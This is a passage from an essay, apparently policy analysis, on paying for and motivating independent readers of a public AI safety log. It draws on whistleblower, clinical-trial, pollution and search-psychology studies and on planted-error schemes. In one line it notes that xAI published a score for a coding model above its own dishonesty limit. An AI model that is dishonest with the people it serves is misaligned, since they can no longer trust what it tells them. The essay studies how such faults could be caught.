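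Li and Sun point out in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns* that EDGAR's server records miss anyone who read the reports on a company's own website, Yahoo Finance or Bloomberg. Even so, some filings drew few requests. EDGAR held more than four million Form 4 filings, in which executives usually disclose dealings in their own company's shares. According to vLex's *How much is too much, how little is too little?*, people requested these forms only 137,013 times, or about once for every 29 forms. Downloads by computer programs rose sharply after 2008, while requests by people stayed flat.

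Drake, Roulstone and Thornock (2015), in *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR*, found that the average user visited EDGAR only a few times a quarter, but a small group used it almost daily and opened many filings. Many in that group were presumably professionals who hoped to profit from what they learned. Even professionals seem to miss things, since share prices have tended to respond only gradually when companies change the wording of their reports.

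Few people could make money this way from an AI safety log. Someone who found a false entry by a publicly traded developer could bet that its shares would fall, but a disputed safety score for one model might barely move the share price of a company as large as Alphabet, Google's parent. It is hard to make such a bet against a privately owned developer.

### Who exposed corporate frauds

A small readership would matter less if the few readers caught most of the false reports. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They searched about 800 news articles per case to find who had started the events that led to its exposure, which was not always the person the press had credited. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather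 than Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called the whistleblower.

In 152 cases, the fraud came to light through someone other than the company's board or top managers:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
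| The company's accounting auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

The SEC and auditors were officially responsible for checking the accounts, yet together they exposed fewer than one fraud in five. Employees and industry regulators often came across evidence while doing other work. Journalists concentrated on big cases, and their share of the frauds exposed rises to 24% if cases are weighted by the size of fines and settlements.

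Money also encouraged employees to report fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of what the government recovers. Healthcare companies get much of their revenue from the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million each.

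People who could not claim a reward had good reason to keep quiet. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Half of the auditors that exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors of other fraudulent companies.

Dyck and colleagues could study only frauds that somebody had exposed, and nearly all of their cases ended in settlements without an admission of guilt. But the difference in healthcare remained when they allowed for other differences between industries. In a summary of the paper, they recommend extending rewards to other corporate frauds and say the healthcare rewards do not seem to have led to an excessive number of frivolous suits.

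For an AI safety log, rewards would be most useful for claims that only insiders can check, such as whether the developer left out its worst result. California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious risks but doesn't pay them. Protection may not be enough, since Dyck and colleagues found no sign that a new law protecting corporate whistleblowers had led more employees to come forward. A share of a small fine would not help much either. Under SB 53's cap, a 15–30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation, which might not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career. The same share of a $1.2 billion fine under the EU's AI Act would be at least $180 million.

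Giving someone a clear duty to look may also work. After a new auditing standard in 2002 gave accounting auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, the share of cases they exposed rose from 6% to 24%. Other things happened at the same time, including the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal, so the standard may not explain the whole increase.

### Clinical trials with missing results

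US law requires the sponsors of certain clinical trials to post their results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of finishing the main measurements. Researchers at Oxford University built a website, the FDAAA TrialsTracker, that lists overdue trials and ranks sponsors. Its software downloads the whole register, applies the legal rules to each trial and checks whether the sponsor has posted results. A program could check an AI safety log for missing entries in much the same way.

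DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre used the same approach in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* to follow the register from March 2018 to September 2019. Of more than 316,000 trials on the register, 4,209 were due to report under the rules. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of these, and either on time or late for 63.8%. The US government's trials had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, an American charity, paid for the work.

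The law makes this kind of monitoring easier by holding sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their own entries. If a trial looks overdue because its sponsor entered the wrong completion date, the sponsor has still broken the law, so a monitor can name the sponsor without investigating every possible excuse. An AI safety log could adopt the same rule for missing tests and late approvals.

But the monitor did little to change sponsors' behaviour, at least at first. The share of trials reported on time stopped improving in July 2018. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could have fined sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each late trial. With 1,523 trials still unreported in September 2019, the fines could have exceeded $15 million a day, yet DeVito and colleagues saw no sign of enforcement. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* asks visitors to call their elected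 representatives and tell them to press the FDA to impose fines.

The FDA has since agreed to publish its preliminary warnings to sponsors, after a campaign group petitioned for this, but it would not commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. In March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Clinical Trials Arena reports that these covered more than 3,000 trials. According to the professional society RAPS, the FDA's website showed no fines for such violations in the previous five years.

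An earlier Oxford project, COMPare, did the harder job of comparing the results in published papers with the outcomes researchers had registered before their trials began. This can reveal that a researcher has dropped a disappointing measure or added a flattering one. The team read all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58, and sent the journals a letter about each. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days.

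An automated monitor can check for missing results every day at little extra cost, so a modest grant may be enough to keep it running. COMPare's readers had to study each paper and then argue with editors. Most of the important entries in an AI safety log would need that slower kind of reading.

### Suing polluters with their own reports

The US Clean Water Act gives readers a more direct way to act on what they find. Factories and sewage works with discharge permits must measure what they release and file regular public reports. If a report shows a discharge above the permitted limit, the polluter has in effect admitted the violation. People affected by the pollution can then sue after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already prosecuting.

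Since the 1980s, environmental groups such as the Natural Resources Defense Council have searched the reports for violations and sued over them. If a suit succeeds, the court can order the polluter to stop, pay a penalty to the US Treasury and cover the plaintiffs' legal and expert costs. The plaintiffs don't receive the penalty, but a group that recovers its costs can afford to bring another case.

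In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the polluter had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995, and the trial court had imposed a penalty of $405,800. The trial court found no proven harm to the river, but the Supreme Court allowed the suit because people living nearby had stopped swimming and fishing there out of a reasonable fear of the pollution.

A similar right would help with AI safety records in which a developer incriminates itself. For example, xAI published a score for Grok Code Fast 1 that was above its own limit on dishonesty. A group that could recover its costs would have had a reason to test xAI's claim that the limit didn't apply to coding models. But SB 53 leaves enforcement to the Attorney General, so the group could not have sued under that law.

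The right to sue would help much less against an invented score of 31% for model M, because the entry would show no violation. Lawsuits might even encourage false entries by making honest ones more expensive. The Clean Water Act counters this by making it a crime to knowingly file a false report and by letting inspectors take their own water samples. Deciding who may sue would also be harder for AI, because a dangerous model's possible victims could live anywhere, while someone who lives beside a polluted river has an obvious stake in it.

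### Eight ways to pay for reading a log

These registers offer several ways to pay for an AI safety log's readers, and certificate monitoring and insurance suggest some others. Each has a different weakness:

| Source of money | Who chooses the reader | What the reader is rewarded for | How developers or funders could gain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public budget | A government | Doing what officials ask | A minister cuts the budget or changes the priorities |
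| Levy on developers | A regulator or independent board | Completing the required checks | Developers gain influence over the board or lobby for a smaller levy |
| Grants | A foundation | Findings that interest the donor | The donor has investments in AI, or loses interest |
| Subscriptions | Customers | Useful alerts | Developers become the largest subscribers |
| Rewards for findings | Readers volunteer | Faults that qualify for a prize | The party that pays defines the prizes too narrowly |
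| Right to sue | Readers volunteer | Violations that are easy to prove | Developers pay for quiet settlements |
| Insurance | An insurer | Predicting claims | Insurers compete for developers' business by asking fewer questions |
| Contract with the developer | The developer | Meeting the terms of the contract | The developer restricts the work or finds another reader |

A levy on developers pays for readers without letting the developers choose them. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up a board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, and fees on those companies provide most of its funding. The SEC appoints the board's members, so a company that dislikes the board's work can't hire a different one. A levy also avoids having to ask for donations every year. But if it pays readers for each completed check, they may rush and find nothing.

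Subscriptions are attractive because customers might pay for reasons other than catching lies. A hospital might pay a monitoring company to learn when a developer had replaced model M, changed its safeguards or withdrawn its approval, just as domain owners subscribe for expiry reminders. The company could use some of the money to look for false entries. But it would probably concentrate on models that many customers use, and neglect a powerful model that only the developer's own staff can use.

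An insurer that covered a developer's liability would have a reason to look for false entries, because it might have to pay for the resulting harm. It could demand private test records before agreeing to the policy. But if it found a false entry, it might raise its price or refuse cover without telling anyone else. It would also care little about the worst disasters, because if a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident causes $1 billion or $100 billion of damage.

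Rewards and the right to sue let any employee, rival or academic with the right knowledge come forward, so no one has to choose the reader in advance. But both pay people for faults they can prove, so readers would tend to look for those. Grants can fund slower work with no certain result, as the Arnold Foundation's did, but few donors want to fund the same work indefinitely.

### Readers chosen by the company they check

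Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests too demanding for a user's own device, uses both chosen readers and rewards. Apple puts a fingerprint of the servers' software in a public append-only log. The device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running logged software, much as a browser rejects unlogged certificates. This makes it hard for Apple to use unlogged software secretly.

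The log doesn't show that the software protects users' data, so someone has to examine the software itself. Apple first gave early access to outside auditors and security researchers it had chosen. In October 2024 it opened the system to everyone, with tools for running the server software on a Mac and the source code for some important parts. It also offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Apple can't now prevent others from examining the software, but it still decides which discoveries earn a reward.

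WhatsApp has a narrower arrangement with Cloudflare, which in 2024 began checking WhatsApp's directory of the public keys that protect users' messages. As the log's auditor, Cloudflare checks that each update adds to the directory without altering its history, then signs the result. If WhatsApp listed a false key for Alice, Cloudflare could confirm that the entry was in the directory, but only Alice's device could detect that the key was not hers.

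An AI developer could make a similar arrangement and truthfully advertise its log as independently audited, even if nobody had ever read the test results in it. A contract should therefore state whether the reader is checking the log itself or the entries in it.

A reader hired by the developer could also lose the work by being too thorough. In the fraud study, half of the accounting auditors that exposed a fraud lost the client. A fixed contract for several years would help, especially if the reader could publish its findings without the developer's consent and only a third party could end the contract early. An arrangement with all these protections would be close to a levy.

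### Why attention fades when faults are rare

Even a well-paid, independent reader may stop noticing faults. The verifier's dilemma explains why people might choose not to check a log that is usually right. Psychologists have found that people who do check are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare.

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports an experiment in which volunteers did an artificial baggage-screening task. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a larger study based on an airport-screening game. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

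People may miss rare targets because they give up sooner when they don't expect to find anything, or because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and blamed mainly mind wandering, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Paying people to find rare targets makes them miss fewer, according to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, but doesn't remove the problem.

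A more direct remedy is to plant extra targets. Airports in many countries use software that inserts a false image of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software immediately identifies the image as a test. Screeners who miss too many have to take more training.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether this also improves detection of real targets. Students searched for a letter T among similar-looking Ls, and only one display in ten contained a T. They found more of the real Ts when the researchers added displays with planted Ts and showed them where the planted Ts were. In a later experiment with two possible target letters, planting increased the share of real targets students found from 68% to about 76%.

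The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students searched for both T and O but all the planted letters were Ts, they got no better at finding Os. If the same is true of people who read AI safety records, a reader who practised only on inflated scores might still overlook missing tests. The planted errors would have to be varied, and even then they would not prepare readers for a kind of false entry that nobody had thought of.

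The evidence is mixed on whether planted targets help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not work better than having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also caused more false alarms, though Becker and colleagues saw no such increase. All these studies involved searching images, often for a few seconds at a time. Someone who spends six hours on a test report may lapse in different ways, so a log's operator would need to test the method before relying on it.

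### How planted errors can pay for reading

Planted errors can also solve part of the payment problem. Truebit, the system that Teutsch and Reitwießner designed for outsourced calculations, uses them to make checking worthwhile even if nobody else ever makes a mistake. It works roughly as follows:

1. A customer posts a calculation, offers a fee for the answer and pays a tax into a prize fund.
2. The system chooses a solver by lottery. The solver prepares a correct answer and a wrong one, and publishes a fingerprint of each so that it can't change them later.
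3. The solver combines a secret number that it committed to earlier with one that the network generates afterwards. The result tells the solver, and nobody else, which answer to submit. About once in a thousand tasks, it has to submit the wrong one.
4. Checkers decide whether to challenge the answer. They have put down a deposit, which they lose if they challenge a correct answer.
5. If someone makes a challenge, the solver reveals the secret number. If the error was planted, the challenger wins a jackpot and the solver supplies the correct answer. If the solver made a real mistake, the network settles the dispute and the solver loses its deposit.

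The jackpot has to cover the cost of all the checks that find nothing. If each check costs $1 and there is one planted error in a thousand tasks, the jackpot must be at least $1,000, even for a checker who never misses an error. If several people catch the same error, each gets a smaller prize. With a jackpot of $100,000, two successful challengers would get $50,000 each and three would get $25,000 each, so a checker can't win more in total by pretending to be several people.

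Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that the tax would be between five and fifty times the cost of the calculation, partly because checkers dislike waiting for an uncertain prize. They also assume that the network can resolve any dispute correctly, which is possible for a calculation but often not for a judgement about a safety test.

The method needs some changes to work with an AI safety log. If an independent body planted an error in one entry in a hundred, and each entry cost $1,000 to read, a reader who caught every planted error would need a prize of $100,000 per error to break even. One who caught half would need $200,000. In a log of 1,000 entries, that reader would find about five of the ten planted errors and earn $1 million, the cost of reading the whole log. Planting errors therefore doesn't make reading cheaper, but the funder pays only if the reader finds something.

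Planted errors would also show what share of errors the reader catches. If a reader found six of ten planted errors and three real ones, it was probably finding about 60% of the errors, so the log might have contained about five real ones. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. A body that planted easier ones could make a poor reader look excellent.

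### Planted errors in a log meant to be truthful

A Truebit customer can wait for the correct answer, but readers of an AI safety log might not know they needed to. If the planted error gave a dangerous model a score below its threshold, a hospital might buy the model before anyone revealed the error. The false entry would also stay in the log, because nobody could delete it.

Planted errors could also give developers an excuse, because a developer caught in a lie could say it had planted the entry as a test. The independent body could prevent this by listing every planted error in advance and putting a fingerprint of the list in the log. Readers could see which errors were deliberate once the body published the list at the end of the year, but until then they couldn't be sure that a particular entry was genuine. SB 53 might also need an exception for planted errors, because it prohibits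 large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

Following the airports' example would be safer. The airport software changes the picture on the screener's screen without putting anything in the passenger's bag. The independent body could similarly leave the log alone and plant errors only in the copies it gives to paid readers. It might lower a score, remove a failed test or move an approval to an earlier date.

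A reader could easily cheat by comparing this copy with the public log, since the altered entry would have no valid proof of inclusion. To prevent this, the body could give readers the entries early and require each reader to submit its findings before the public version appeared. A delay of a week or two would probably be acceptable for a routine test, but not for an urgent incident. For entries that couldn't wait, the body could invent developers and models. It would have to make their paperwork convincing, which a language model could probably help with.

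Planting errors only in private copies would not reward volunteers who read the public log. They would still depend on rewards for finding real faults, or on interest in the subject. The method is therefore better suited to checking the work of salaried readers.

### What a year's reading would cost

Suppose a log receives 1,000 entries a year and each takes six hours to read properly. Reading them all would take 6,000 hours a year, so the log would need about 3.5 full-time readers working 1,700 hours each. At the $1,000 per entry assumed earlier, they would cost $1 million a year, including their equipment and managers.

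This is small beside some public budgets but far beyond what volunteers could pay:

| Source | Amount | How it compares with the $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | £66 million for 2025/26 | The reading would take less than 2% of the budget |
| The American testing centre | $10 million | The reading would take a tenth of the budget |
| An online appeal for The Midas Project and another charity | $490 in donations | The donations would pay for half of one entry |
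| AI Lab Watch at its launch | No funding | Its founder would have had to work unpaid |

METR found twelve companies with published safety frameworks. If they split the cost equally, each would pay about $83,000 a year. The largest developers could easily afford that, though a levy might charge a small company less. If the log grew to 4,000 entries, it would need about 14 readers and $4 million a year. Having two people read every entry would double the cost.

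Software could reduce the bill. At the error rates assumed earlier, an automated checker would flag about 58 entries in a log of 1,000. Reviewing those for six hours each would take about 350 hours, and having people read a random 100 of the unflagged entries would add 600. The 950 hours would cost about $160,000, which a foundation or a small levy could cover. But the checker would probably miss a false entry that matched all the developer's other documents. That entry would have only about a one-in-ten chance of landing in the random sample, and the person who read it might still see nothing wrong.

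None of these figures includes testing the models again. Six hours would be enough to read a report on capability C, compare it with the developer's safety framework and write to the developer with questions, but not to recruit specialists, repeat the test and investigate why the new score was different. METR and Redwood Research spent six days reconstructing what OpenAI's agents had done in one week in July. Investigating only ten entries a year, at $100,000 each, would double the cost of the log's readers.
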